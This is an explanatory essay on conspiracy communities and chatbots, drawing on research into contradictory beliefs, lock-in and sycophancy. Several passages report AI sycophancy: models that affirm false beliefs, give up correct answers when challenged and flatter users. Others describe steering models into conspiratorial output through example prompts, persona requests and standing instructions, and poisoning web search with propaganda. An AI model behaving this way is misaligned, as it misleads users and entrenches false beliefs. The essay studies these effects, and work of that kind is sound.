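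But belief in two contradictory theories can be positively correlated even if nobody believes both. Anyone who thinks Diana died in an ordinary car accident will strongly disagree both that she was murdered and that she faked her death, and enough such people will produce a positive correlation by themselves. *Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation with 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The overall correlation between rival theories was 0.40. It was 0.43 among people who accepted the official account. Among those who rejected it, the correlation was −0.13, and −0.25 when one theory said the person was dead and the other said they were alive. In the British sample, people who rejected the official account of Diana's death rated the murder theory 3.68 out of 5 on average and the faked-death theory 1.31.

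Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, agree that the correlations were misleading, but they think incoherence is real and that researchers should measure it person by person. They treat each rating as a probability. If two theories cannot both be true, the probabilities that someone gives them must not add up to more than 1. It is reasonable to think there is a 50% chance that your keys are in the front door and a 50% chance that they are in the kitchen, but not a 90% chance of each. A person's incoherence is the distance from their pair of answers to the nearest pair that obeys the rule:

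I = max(0, (P(A) + P(B) − 1) / √2)

The score is 0 for anyone who obeys the rule and reaches about 0.71 for someone who is certain of both theories.

They applied it to 8,590 people from eight earlier studies. In their model, the probability of giving at least one incoherent pair of answers rises from 3% for people with the least conspiratorial outlook to 91% for those with the most. Of the people in the more conspiratorial half of the scale, 58% were incoherent on at least one pair, compared with 11% of the rest. Among people who gave incoherent answers, those with a more conspiratorial outlook also tended to depart further from the rule, an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33.

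Most of these people (7,641) were van Prooijen and colleagues' participants, so the two teams drew opposite conclusions largely from the same answers. They can both be right about the numbers because they asked different questions. Among people who reject an official story, confidence in one alternative generally doesn't come with confidence in its rival. But these people are still more likely than others to give competing explanations levels of belief that add up to more than 100%.

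That second finding is weaker than it sounds. On a five-point scale, "strongly agree" converts to a probability of 1 and "disagree" to 0.25. If somebody is sure that Diana was murdered and ticks "disagree" instead of "strongly disagree" for the theory that she faked her death, the two probabilities add up to 1.25 and the person counts as incoherent, though they plainly don't think she is both dead and alive. The 91% therefore measures overconfidence as well as outright contradiction, which is much rarer. Miani and colleagues report that, on average, fewer than 3% of van Prooijen's participants endorsed both theories in a pair.

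Miani and colleagues designed a second experiment partly because committing to one theory makes it harder for a believer to stay coherent. They gave 469 Americans invented news stories and asked directly for probabilities. In one story, a politician's eight-year-old daughter disappears from ski school and comes home three days later. Some pairs of explanations were conspiratorial (her father hid her to misuse public funds, or she escaped from people who had secretly forced her to work), and some involved accidents (she fell from a cliff, or an avalanche caught her). Other pairs consisted of a claim and its denial, whose probabilities must add to 1.

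People with a more conspiratorial outlook broke the rule more often when given a claim and its denial, whether or not the claim involved a plot. When given two rival explanations, they broke it more often only if both were conspiratorial. The researchers infer that these people generally pay less attention to whether their answers are consistent, and are also drawn to anything that fits a suspicious view of the world. This seems plausible, but at least one of the pairs is not strictly exclusive, since an avalanche can sweep a child off a cliff.

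### One suspicion running through many texts

The pull towards suspicious explanations also shows up in what people write. *Interconnectedness and (in)coherence as a signature of conspiracy worldviews* (Miani, Hills and Bangerter, 2022) compared 23,937 conspiracy web pages with 72,806 other pages on the same events. The conspiracy pages covered slightly more of the 39 tracked subjects, such as 9/11 and COVID-19, averaging 1.29 subjects a page against 1.07. Paragraphs within a conspiracy page shared less vocabulary than paragraphs within other pages. Yet conspiracy pages from different sites, on different subjects, resembled one another more than the other pages did.

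The researchers take this as evidence of one worldview behind many separate topics. Shared vocabulary is only an indirect measure of a shared worldview, since people can pick up a way of writing about cover-ups without adopting the beliefs behind it. The result is also consistent with the sparse Pizzagate graph. Tangherlini's software counted stated relations, and 9/11 and vaccines can appear on the same page with little explanation of how they are related.

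Distrust of the powerful does not make people accept every conspiracy theory. Some theories hold that scientists exaggerate climate change, and others that industry hides how bad it is. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* (de Gourville, Douglas and Sutton, 2025) found only a weak and unstable positive correlation between these two kinds of belief across four studies. People who held either kind tended to believe in conspiracies generally, but the two kinds differed in how they related to conservatism and denial of climate science. A new claim has to fit a community's politics as well as its distrust of the powerful.

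### How a chatbot could add coherence

The argument that chatbots strengthen conspiracy narratives starts from the premise that a forum's theory is spread over thousands of posts, with gaps and contradictions that members have not resolved. The history of baking and the loosely joined paragraphs of conspiracy pages both support this.

The next premise is that a chatbot will supply missing links on request. Bakers might spend an evening looking for a connection between a restaurant and a campaign donor, while a model can write a plausible one in seconds. If members added enough links that did not depend on WikiLeaks, the Pizzagate graph would stay connected with WikiLeaks removed, even though nobody had found new evidence. Tangherlini and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that anyone who has a narrative's actors and relations can generate new posts that fit it. They thought people might use this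 to spread conspiracy theories or, just as easily, to disrupt them.

A chatbot can also reconcile contradictions, usually by adding an assumption. Even the Diana theories become compatible if she staged the crash and British intelligence found and killed her a year later. But every added detail is one more thing that has to be true, and for any two claims, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). People often judge the more detailed story likelier anyway, an error called the conjunction fallacy, so a reconciled theory can seem sounder to its readers while becoming less probable. De Gourville and colleagues cite research that links this fallacy to conspiracy beliefs.

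In a collage of screenshots, readers can see different usernames, dates and tones. If a member asks a chatbot to turn forty posts into an essay, the result has smooth transitions and a single tone. The chatbot can do this without adding a link or removing a contradiction, so all three kinds of coherence may be unchanged. But the reader loses the evidence that the claims came from forty people, some of whom disagreed.

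The argument also assumes that members accept the new text and build on it, and that they find the tidier account harder to doubt than the untidy one. One episode from 2024 is relevant to whether members accept such text. The second assumption is the least supported step in the argument, since none of the research above tested whether tidying a theory makes people more confident in it.

### Michael Flynn's denial

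Michael Flynn, a retired general and Donald Trump's former national security adviser, was one of QAnon's heroes. He spoke at rallies with QAnon themes, but in a private phone call in 2021 he called the theory "total nonsense". The Daily Dot's *QAnon believers blown away by ChatGPT 'proof' conspiracy is real* (2024) reports that a member of The Great Awakening, a pro-QAnon message board, asked ChatGPT how Flynn's denunciation of Q "could play into asymmetric psychological warfare".

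According to the answer the member posted, the denial gave Flynn "plausible deniability". Open support for Q could attract legal and media scrutiny, and he could go on helping the movement's "digital soldiers" by keeping his distance. The answer went on for seven more bullet points, and one reader called it the "most concise and sensible explanation I've ever seen".

Followers had been struggling with three contradictory claims: that Flynn knew Q was genuine, that he had called Q nonsense, and that he meant what he said. ChatGPT's answer removed the contradiction by dropping the third claim. It also linked Flynn, the law, the press and the digital soldiers, and fitted the belief that Trump's allies were fighting a secret war. The user had already assumed most of this by asking only how the denial could serve such a war. The answer presented that possibility as what Flynn was doing, and readers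 took it as an explanation of what had happened.

The story also makes Flynn's words useless as evidence. A statement counts for a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. If followers read his praise of QAnon as support and his denial as cover, nothing he says can count against the theory. They have lost a way to find out they are wrong, which could make the theory feel more secure.

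ChatGPT's contribution is less clear. Followers had been making excuses for Flynn since the call became known, and one member replied that he had already "thought it through logically" and reached the same conclusion. ChatGPT may have given them a better-written version of an idea they already had. Another member then put the question to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok's response described QAnon as a source of conspiracy theories and suggested that Flynn might be trying to clear up misinformation. Members disliked this, and one praised ChatGPT's answers as far better. The board chose between the two chatbots' accounts the same way bakers had chosen between human ones, by whether they agreed with what members already believed.

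All of this comes from a single press report about one thread, and nobody measured the members' confidence before or after. Both companies have replaced their models several times since October 2024, so the contrast is poor evidence about how either chatbot would answer now.

### When contradictions are useful

Making a conspiracy theory more consistent might weaken its community, because a loose theory lets people with incompatible ideas stay in the same group. One QAnon follower could regard Flynn as a traitor and another as a secret ally, and both could keep reading the same board. If a single official explanation settles the matter, followers who held the other view have a reason to leave.

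The closest evidence comes from a survey of 252 school and university students in Serbia. *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?* (Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković, 2019) reports that 48% agreed with at least one pair of theories that the researchers classed as mutually exclusive. Most of these pairs were about where HIV was manufactured, and a determined believer could reconcile them by supposing that several laboratories worked together. Only 2% agreed both that the former president Slobodan Milošević was murdered in prison and that he faked his death.

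The researchers then interviewed 26 of the students who had endorsed such pairs. Some kept what they saw as the core of both theories and played down the details. Others treated the theories as possible versions of events and did not feel they had to choose between them. Lukić and colleagues concluded that believers are less irrational than people sometimes claim. The interviews suggest how a group might live with contradictions, but the study looked at individual students, so it cannot show that contradictions keep a community together.

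The objection is strongest if everyone reads the same tidy text. But chatbots mostly write for one person at a time, and two members with opposite views of Flynn can each get a well-argued case for their view. Each member's theory would then become more consistent, while the community's beliefs as a whole became less so. QAnon's history suggests that a group can survive this as long as its members share the overarching belief.

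None of the studies above compares a community's coherence before and after its members started using chatbots. The web-page study by Miani and colleagues came out a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a researcher could use it as a baseline and repeat the analysis on newer pages from the same sites. Changes in vocabulary would be hard to interpret, because text from the same few models tends to sound alike whatever its users believe. Tangherlini's deletion test would be more informative. If removing a particular source once split a theory's graph into separate pieces but no longer does, community members have added links that don't depend on that source. To attribute those links to chatbots, the researcher would also need a similar community that had hardly used them.

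## Models that learn a community's texts

When ChatGPT explained away Michael Flynn's denial of QAnon, it used the phrase "digital soldiers", as a QAnon follower might. The phrase could have come from the user's messages, a web search or the model's training text. A phrase from the user's messages would affect only that chat unless the software stored it in memory, while one learned in training could appear in anyone's chat until OpenAI replaced the model.

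### Who controls each route

A community has least control over general training, because the developer chooses which web text to use. The community can only publish text and hope that the developer includes it. Undark's *How Does ChatGPT — and Its Maker — Handle Vaccine Conspiracies?* lists the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model: Wikipedia, collections of books, part of the Common Crawl web archive, and articles that enough Reddit users had upvoted. OpenAI's researchers took the upvotes as a sign that people approved of an article. This filter probably removes a lot of junk, but members of conspiracy forums also upvote articles. Text that gets through can affect every user of the model, and deleting the original web page afterwards doesn't remove the text from the model's parameters.

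A group has much more control if it fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. The group needs either a model whose parameters anyone can download or a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. The fine-tuned model lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy, but it affects only the people who use it.

Standing instructions are a cheaper way to get a similar chatbot without changing the model's parameters. NEJM Clinician describes a test in which researchers told five leading models to answer health questions wrongly but in polished scientific language. Four of the models gave false answers every time, and the fifth, Claude, did so 40% of the time. Whoever runs the chatbot can rewrite its instructions in a minute. But if the chatbot uses another company's model, that company can close the operator's account or train the next version to refuse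 such instructions.

Users can also paste a community's writing into a conversation or have the chatbot find it by web search. The text affects the chatbot's responses immediately, but only in that conversation unless a memory feature carries it over. Users choose what they paste, while what the chatbot finds by searching depends partly on the people who wrote the pages and the company that ranks the results.

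### GPT-3's answers about QAnon

An early experiment showed that a few lines pasted into a prompt could greatly change a model's answers. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) asked GPT-3 questions about QAnon, then repeated them after showing it some answers in a believer's voice. They worked at a research centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute in California, and OpenAI had given them access to the model.

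Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered questions about QAnon much like an encyclopaedia. It gave the date and message board of Q's first post, said there was no evidence that Q was a military intelligence official, and said that QAnon had posted antisemitic comments. When the researchers put three question-and-answer pairs before the questions, GPT-3, with the same parameters, answered that Q was a high-level government insider and that QAnon was not antisemitic.

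The examples led GPT-3 to assert beliefs it had previously only reported, and they also changed the content of its answers. In the first round, GPT-3 said QAnon claimed that John F. Kennedy Jr. had faked his death, but in the second it answered that the Deep State had murdered him. These answers contradict each other but fit the same suspicion, as do the two theories about Princess Diana. GPT-3 also extended the story to vaccines and cast the Rothschilds and Bill Gates as the villains.

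McGuffie and Newhouse published the output of their first or second attempt at each prompt to avoid selecting the most alarming of many. But they didn't measure how often the effect occurred or show the answers to believers or undecided readers. They therefore inferred the risk of radicalisation they warned about from how convincing the text looked to specialists.

GPT-3 clearly reduced the effort involved. In 2019 the same centre had fine-tuned GPT-2, the previous model, on the manifestos of white supremacist killers. The fine-tuning took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, and the resulting model wrote everything in the style of a manifesto. With GPT-3, a user could get a similar result in seconds by pasting in a few paragraphs, and could switch ideologies by pasting in different ones.

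For the 2021 report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. One was "narrative seeding", or inventing material from which a conspiracy theory could grow. The researchers gave GPT-3 six of Q's posts and had it write more in the same style. They reported that it matched the style easily and made up its own story around familiar villains such as Hillary Clinton. Its writing often lost focus, but this was barely noticeable in posts as vague as Q's. GPT-3 also did well at a related task, expanding a headline into a medium-length story that fitted a given worldview, and was more consistent after fine-tuning.

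Research ethics ruled out showing the imitation drops to QAnon followers, so nobody knows how they would have reacted. Good imitation might not have been enough, because a drop also needed the right tripcode or a place in the archives. The test also left out baking, the followers' interpretation of drops, which was most of the work. CSET's researchers put more weight on quantity, because releasing many narratives raises the chance that one of them spreads.

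GPT-3, from 2020, tended to continue whatever pattern it was given. Later models differ from it mainly in their post-training. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI used to refine ChatGPT, 40 contractors wrote ideal answers, ranked the model's outputs and flagged conspiracy theories. OpenAI let the contractors decide what counted as a conspiracy theory. Ryan Lowe, who worked on the project, told Undark that this was tricky because "some conspiracy theories are true — a very small number".

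In 2023, Brooke Borel of Undark tried and failed to get ChatGPT to endorse theories about vaccine microchips and chemtrails. *The New York Times* did get a false story about Pfizer by asking for it in the voice of Joseph Mercola, a prominent opponent of vaccines. When Borel repeated the newspaper's wording about a week later, ChatGPT refused. Lowe expected OpenAI to keep patching such tricks and users to keep finding new ones. Post-training had changed what ChatGPT wrote by default, but the model could still produce Mercola's claims in his style. A chatbot that could not describe those claims would be of little use to people who wanted to check them.

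### Chatbots built for believers

Groups that dislike these defaults can build their own chatbots. Mike Adams, who founded the conspiracy site Natural News, announced one in late 2023. According to Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023), Adams promised a free model based on open-source systems and millions of documents by more than a thousand authors. He said people would run it offline on their own computers, where "Big Tech" could not censor it. David Gorski, the surgeon who writes the blog, suspected that Adams would just relabel an old search program as AI.

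In 2025 the Australian news site Crikey reported on Adams's chatbot Neo-LLM. According to Tangermann's summary of the report in *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions*, the training material included more than 100,000 Natural News articles. Crikey also covered a custom chatbot meant to talk parents out of vaccinating their children. VICE quotes Adams describing Neo-LLM's material as content "typically censored or missing from search engines and other LLMs".

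Brighteon, another of Adams's ventures, advertises a 12-billion-parameter model called Enoch, small enough to run on a phone. A phone company sells handsets and laptops with Enoch already installed. No developer can withdraw or correct the model remotely while the device stays offline. To demonstrate Enoch, Brighteon posted an answer that calls climate change a "junk science hoax". But the question had used the same words and asked why the claim was true, so any chatbot that tends to agree with its users might have given a similar answer. A neutral question would have been a better test of the training's effect.

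The number of people who use these chatbots is unknown. Tangermann found no download figures for Neo-LLM, only tens of thousands of views for its promotional videos. Kremidas-Courtney (2026), in *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate*, writes that Neo-LLM is spreading on Rumble and Telegram and helps users draft anti-vaccine petitions, but also gives no numbers. The article is an argument for stricter regulation, and it is inconsistent about who trained the model, crediting Adams's supporters in one place and Adams in another.

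There is better evidence that people use Uncensored AI, a chatbot that Jason Dick and Troy Weber founded in Omaha, Nebraska, in 2023. Thomas and Schumann (2026), in *Uncensored AI*, report on a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In the study, the chatbot claimed that Israeli agents had killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and that Donald Trump had staged attempts on his own life. Several influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X posted screenshots of such answers, though that figure doesn't show how many people saw or believed them.

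Thomas and Schumann also ran their own tests for Euronews, in which Uncensored AI denied the Holocaust and described the "Great Replacement", the theory that elites are deliberately replacing Europeans with migrants, as documented policy. Most of its answers were like this, often with swearing and insults to sceptics, but it sometimes answered the same question more carefully. Its makers may have trained a model on conspiracy texts or only given an ordinary model aggressive instructions, which the health experiment shows could be enough.

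Such a chatbot mainly gives the community an apparent second opinion. Someone who downloads Neo-LLM has probably already read Natural News. VICE describes users who post their transcripts as "proof" that even AI agrees with them. With Neo-LLM, this is a nearly pure case of Nguyen's bootstrapped corroboration, because the model is trained on the site's articles and its answers then seem to confirm them independently. People who later see a screenshot can't tell this from the image, because it shows neither the training text nor the instructions and can leave out earlier parts of the conversation.

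### Pages that chatbots find

A group can also try to influence chatbots it does not control by publishing large numbers of web pages. The best-documented attempts come from governments rather than belief communities, but a community could use the same method. The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Moscow-based "Pravda" network 33% of the time. Seven of them cited the network's articles. The citations suggest that at least some of the false answers came from web search. If so, a developer could block the sites without retraining the model.

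A second NewsGuard audit found that false information in chatbots' answers on news topics rose from 18% to 35% in a year. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics in 2024 but answered every one a year later. The comparison therefore calls for some caution, because the chatbots had more opportunities to be wrong as well as right in the second year.

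By August 2026, test results had improved. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared since December 2025. NPR's headline said the chatbots did "surprisingly well". A month earlier, Euronews (2026) had reported that chatbots were citing Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions. These findings are compatible, because a chatbot can cite a propaganda page without repeating its false claim. All these tests start from known falsehoods, so their percentages don't measure how often someone with an ordinary question gets a false answer.

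### The lock-in hypothesis

Training could also return a community's text to it, though more slowly. A member posts something a chatbot wrote, a developer collects the post, and the next model learns from it and repeats the idea to more people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that loops of this kind will eventually entrench false beliefs in a whole population. They focus on what models learn from users' preferences and conversations, but the reasoning also applies to posts.

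Their mathematical model has one chatbot and N − 1 users, all estimating the same number, such as the temperature of a lake. In every round, each user takes a slightly inaccurate reading. The users never talk to one another. They tell the chatbot their current estimates, the chatbot combines these, and the users adjust their estimates to the result. They mistakenly treat the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although their own earlier opinions are part of it.

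How much damage this does depends on two weights. The chatbot gives each user's opinion the weight λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's opinion the weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. Confidence that travels from the users to the chatbot and back is multiplied on each round trip by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, the influence of old opinions fades, and everyone's estimate converges on the true temperature as new readings come in. If it is above 1, that influence grows exponentially, while each new reading adds only a fixed amount of information. Errors in the first few readings then outweigh all later evidence, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of anyone's estimate settling on the true value is zero. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the number above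 1.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the theorem sets no minimum error, so settling on 12.01 degrees when the lake is at exactly 12 counts as a false belief. Second, the example with 100 users assumes that the chatbot gives each person a fixed weight, regardless of how many users there are. If it averaged their opinions instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), the expression would reduce to λ₂, and lock-in would happen only if people trusted the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows, so a large group may not meet the condition.

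The general version of the theorem also applies equally to people and machines. Forum members who trust one another too much could lock themselves into an error without any chatbot, which is roughly what the bakers did. A chatbot matters in this account because it connects people who would otherwise have made up their minds separately.

To see how the process might look in words, Qiu and colleagues had a small OpenAI model play 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model also played an authority that these people consulted, which had no knowledge of its own and only summarized what the group believed. On all four topics the group ended up close to one extreme, although some of the simulated people moderated their views along the way. Because the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority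 and gave them no new facts, the simulation is more an illustration of the hypothesis than a test of it.

### What the usage data show

For a test on real people, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through a site that mirrored ChatGPT. They could not observe what these people believed, so they measured how varied their messages were. They arranged about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations in a tree, with general ones near the root and specific ones at the tips. The diversity of a set of messages is

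D = 1 − log(E[|T| / |Tᵤᵥ|]) / log|T|

where |T| is the size of the whole tree and |Tᵤᵥ| is the size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts, u and v, picked at random from the messages. E is the average over many such picks. D is 1 if the concepts are unrelated, so that only the whole tree contains both, and 0 if they are all identical.

The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On the main measure, this happened at all three replacements with data, though other measures gave conflicting results for the third. Over the whole year, however, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. In all six analyses, new versions were associated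 with lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in more than the age of its training data, and people may start using it for other things. A narrower range of subjects is also a poor measure of conviction, since a person who asks about abortion every day may be changing their mind about it. People do post chatbots' answers, and developers do train on web pages and users' conversations. Above all, though, the study doesn't follow any particular belief from users' messages into a model and back out to other users, so it doesn't show that a community's belief came back stronger.

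### Writing for future models

Some people want models to learn a community's texts, including Spiralist writers who post material about AI awakening in the hope that it will become training data. This shows only what they intend, because a text on a public website may or may not be used for training.

Spiralists have had more obvious success with text placed in a model's context window. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes "seeds", short texts that people share so that others can call up a similar persona in their own chatbot. Lopez traces nearly all the personas to some form of ChatGPT, but reports that users fairly often carry them to other models. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, treats this spread between users and models as something like an infection and uses parasitology to make predictions about it.

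When a persona appears in another company's chatbot just after someone pastes in a seed, the cause may be the pasted text rather than training. The three pairs of answers that McGuffie and Newhouse gave GPT-3 also worked through the prompt. Memory makes such effects last longer, and Gizmodo reports that Lopez sees a possible link between the first wave of these personas and ChatGPT's then-new ability to remember earlier chats. Evidence that training plays a part would have to come from a new model with memory and web search turned off. If that model took up the persona from an ordinary opening more readily than its predecessor did, the cause could be Spiralist text in its training data or other changes in how the developer trained it.

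The Spiralists have probably written too little to make up much of a model's training data. Even the 100,000 Natural News articles, at a generous thousand words each, come to 100 million words, or 0.01% of a trillion, and developers train on trillions. Developers also filter their data, and removing repetitive or low-quality pages would probably remove many seeds. A small share can still matter if almost every page that uses a certain phrase comes from one community, because a model then has little else from which to learn what the phrase means.

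GPT-3 learned QAnon's lore in some detail from what must have been a tiny part of its training text, and some of that text was probably journalism about QAnon rather than followers' own writing. Yet when McGuffie and Newhouse questioned it without giving examples, its answers were mostly neutral, even though OpenAI did little post-training at the time. A community that gets its texts into the training data may therefore teach a model its vocabulary without making the model's answers favor its beliefs. To change the default answers, the texts would also have to outweigh what other people have written on the subject, and their effect would have to last through the developer's later tuning.

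## Sycophancy and how agreement can produce false certainty

Post-training can keep a chatbot from repeating a community's claims by default, but it can also make the chatbot agree with its users. A forum member may then become more convinced of a theory after talking to the chatbot, even if the model learned nothing from the forum. The effect such sycophancy could have on someone's beliefs depends partly on what the term covers.

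### Agreement, warmth and invention

Suppose the member who suspects the city of hiding the cause of the power cut tells a chatbot that a van outside the substation proves sabotage. The chatbot could reply politely, "That's reasonable to ask about, but repair crews park there most weeks," or warmly, "Three days without heating sounds miserable," without endorsing the claim. The reply "You're right, it's hard to explain that van any other way" is sycophantic because it endorses the claim without adding any evidence.

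Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions for calling a reply sycophantic: the user has expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less reliable, for instance by omitting a correction or sounding too certain. A chatbot that changes its answer because the user has produced a new document is not sycophantic by this test, since the reply has become no less reliable. A sycophantic reply need not contain a false statement. If a community member asks who ordered the sabotage of a substation and the chatbot lists the officials who had keys, every name may be correct, but the chatbot has accepted the premise that someone ordered sabotage. Li and colleagues have tried their test on only 48 examples, so it is uncertain how consistently other people would apply it.

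Experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, about 94% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem. They broadly agreed that it includes siding with a user's claims, whether openly or by selective framing, but were divided over whether it includes softened criticism and a comforting tone. Tests also measure different behaviors, so a percentage for "sycophancy" means little without a description of the test. One that measures whether models give in to factual objections ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model, while another that measures validation in personal advice ranked it the least.

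Warmth and sycophancy are distinct, but training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. When they fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise rewrites instead, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm rewrites contained "validating language" as well as sympathy, so some of the agreement may have come directly from the training text.

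A warm tone seems to do little to convince people by itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 participants read or discussed advice about personal conflicts. Those who got sycophantic advice rated themselves between 25% and 62% more "in the right" than those who got critical advice. One experiment also varied the tone, and a friendly, human-like style made no significant difference to this rating. The critical advice told people they were wrong, so part of the gap may come from criticism lowering their confidence rather than agreement raising it.

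Sycophancy is separate from invention, or "hallucination". A chatbot that makes up a court case in answer to a neutral question is hallucinating but not being sycophantic. A chatbot can also be sycophantic while saying only true things, by listing just the facts that support the user's side, so fact-checking its reply would not reveal the problem.

### How ratings reward agreement

In post-training, human raters usually pick the better of two replies to the same message. The developer then trains a separate program, the preference model, to predict these choices and score the chatbot's replies in the raters' place. If raters favour agreement even slightly, the preference model can learn to reward it, even though nobody intended this.

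*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) presents early evidence for this explanation from tests of five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often dropped correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

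The researchers then analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply the rater chose. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. The preference model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction for 95% of common misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures apply to unusually persuasive agreement.

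A small preference can have a large effect once training optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of the training in which the probability of each reply changes according to

P_new(reply) ∝ P_old(reply) × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the optimisation. They prove that agreement with false claims increases exactly when agreeing replies tend to get more of this exponential weight than corrections do. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and that agreeing replies all score slightly higher than corrections. If β times the difference in reward is 0.5, agreement rises to 41%. With four times the optimisation and the same raters, it rises to 76%. A model that never agreed with the claim in the first place would give the training nothing to amplify.

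More recent measurements suggest that raters do like agreement, but how much they like it varies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded replies in three sets of human comparisons, including the Anthropic data that Sharma's team had used. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in a set from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made mistaken moral or personal claims, Arena voters still favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while raters in the five-country set slightly favoured disagreement. A general liking for flattery therefore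 doesn't fully explain sycophancy, and developers can reduce it by choosing raters and instructions carefully.

Sycophancy also has causes other than ratings. Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that scoring instructions emphasising values such as empathy or social harmony could reward agreement. They deliberately chose values likely to do this, and the effect on one small model was about 3 percentage points. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. This matters for chatbots with memory, which add notes about a user's beliefs in much the same way.

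Models show some deference before any rating takes place. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed 13 versions of small open models from pre-training to release. Every model fresh from pre-training shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable speaker. Models at that stage mostly kept their answers after a bare objection, but every post-trained version sometimes gave them up. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. These were multiple-choice tests, which may be a poor guide to how models behave in a week of conversation about a substation.

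Users' preferences give companies a reason to keep some sycophancy. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic advice about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, which users dislike to different degrees, so a company could remove the gushing tone that users notice and keep the agreement.

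### A simulated conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether agreement could mislead somebody who draws correct conclusions from the evidence. Their simulated user is choosing between two answers, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. One answer is true (here, that they are safe), and the user starts out giving each a probability of 50%. Every round of conversation has four steps:

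1. The user voices one of the two opinions at random, in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds and says the opposite in the other 30%.
2. The chatbot draws two items of evidence, such as a study of autism and a report of one child's reaction to a flu jab. Each item independently supports the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
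3. The chatbot reports one item. An impartial reply picks an item at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would most increase the user's belief in the opinion they have just voiced, even if that means misreporting an item.
4. The user updates their belief and starts the next round with it.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic rather than impartial. The chatbot has no plan to convince the user of either answer.

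The update follows Bayes' rule, where H is one of the two answers:

p(H | reply) ∝ p(reply | H) × p(H)

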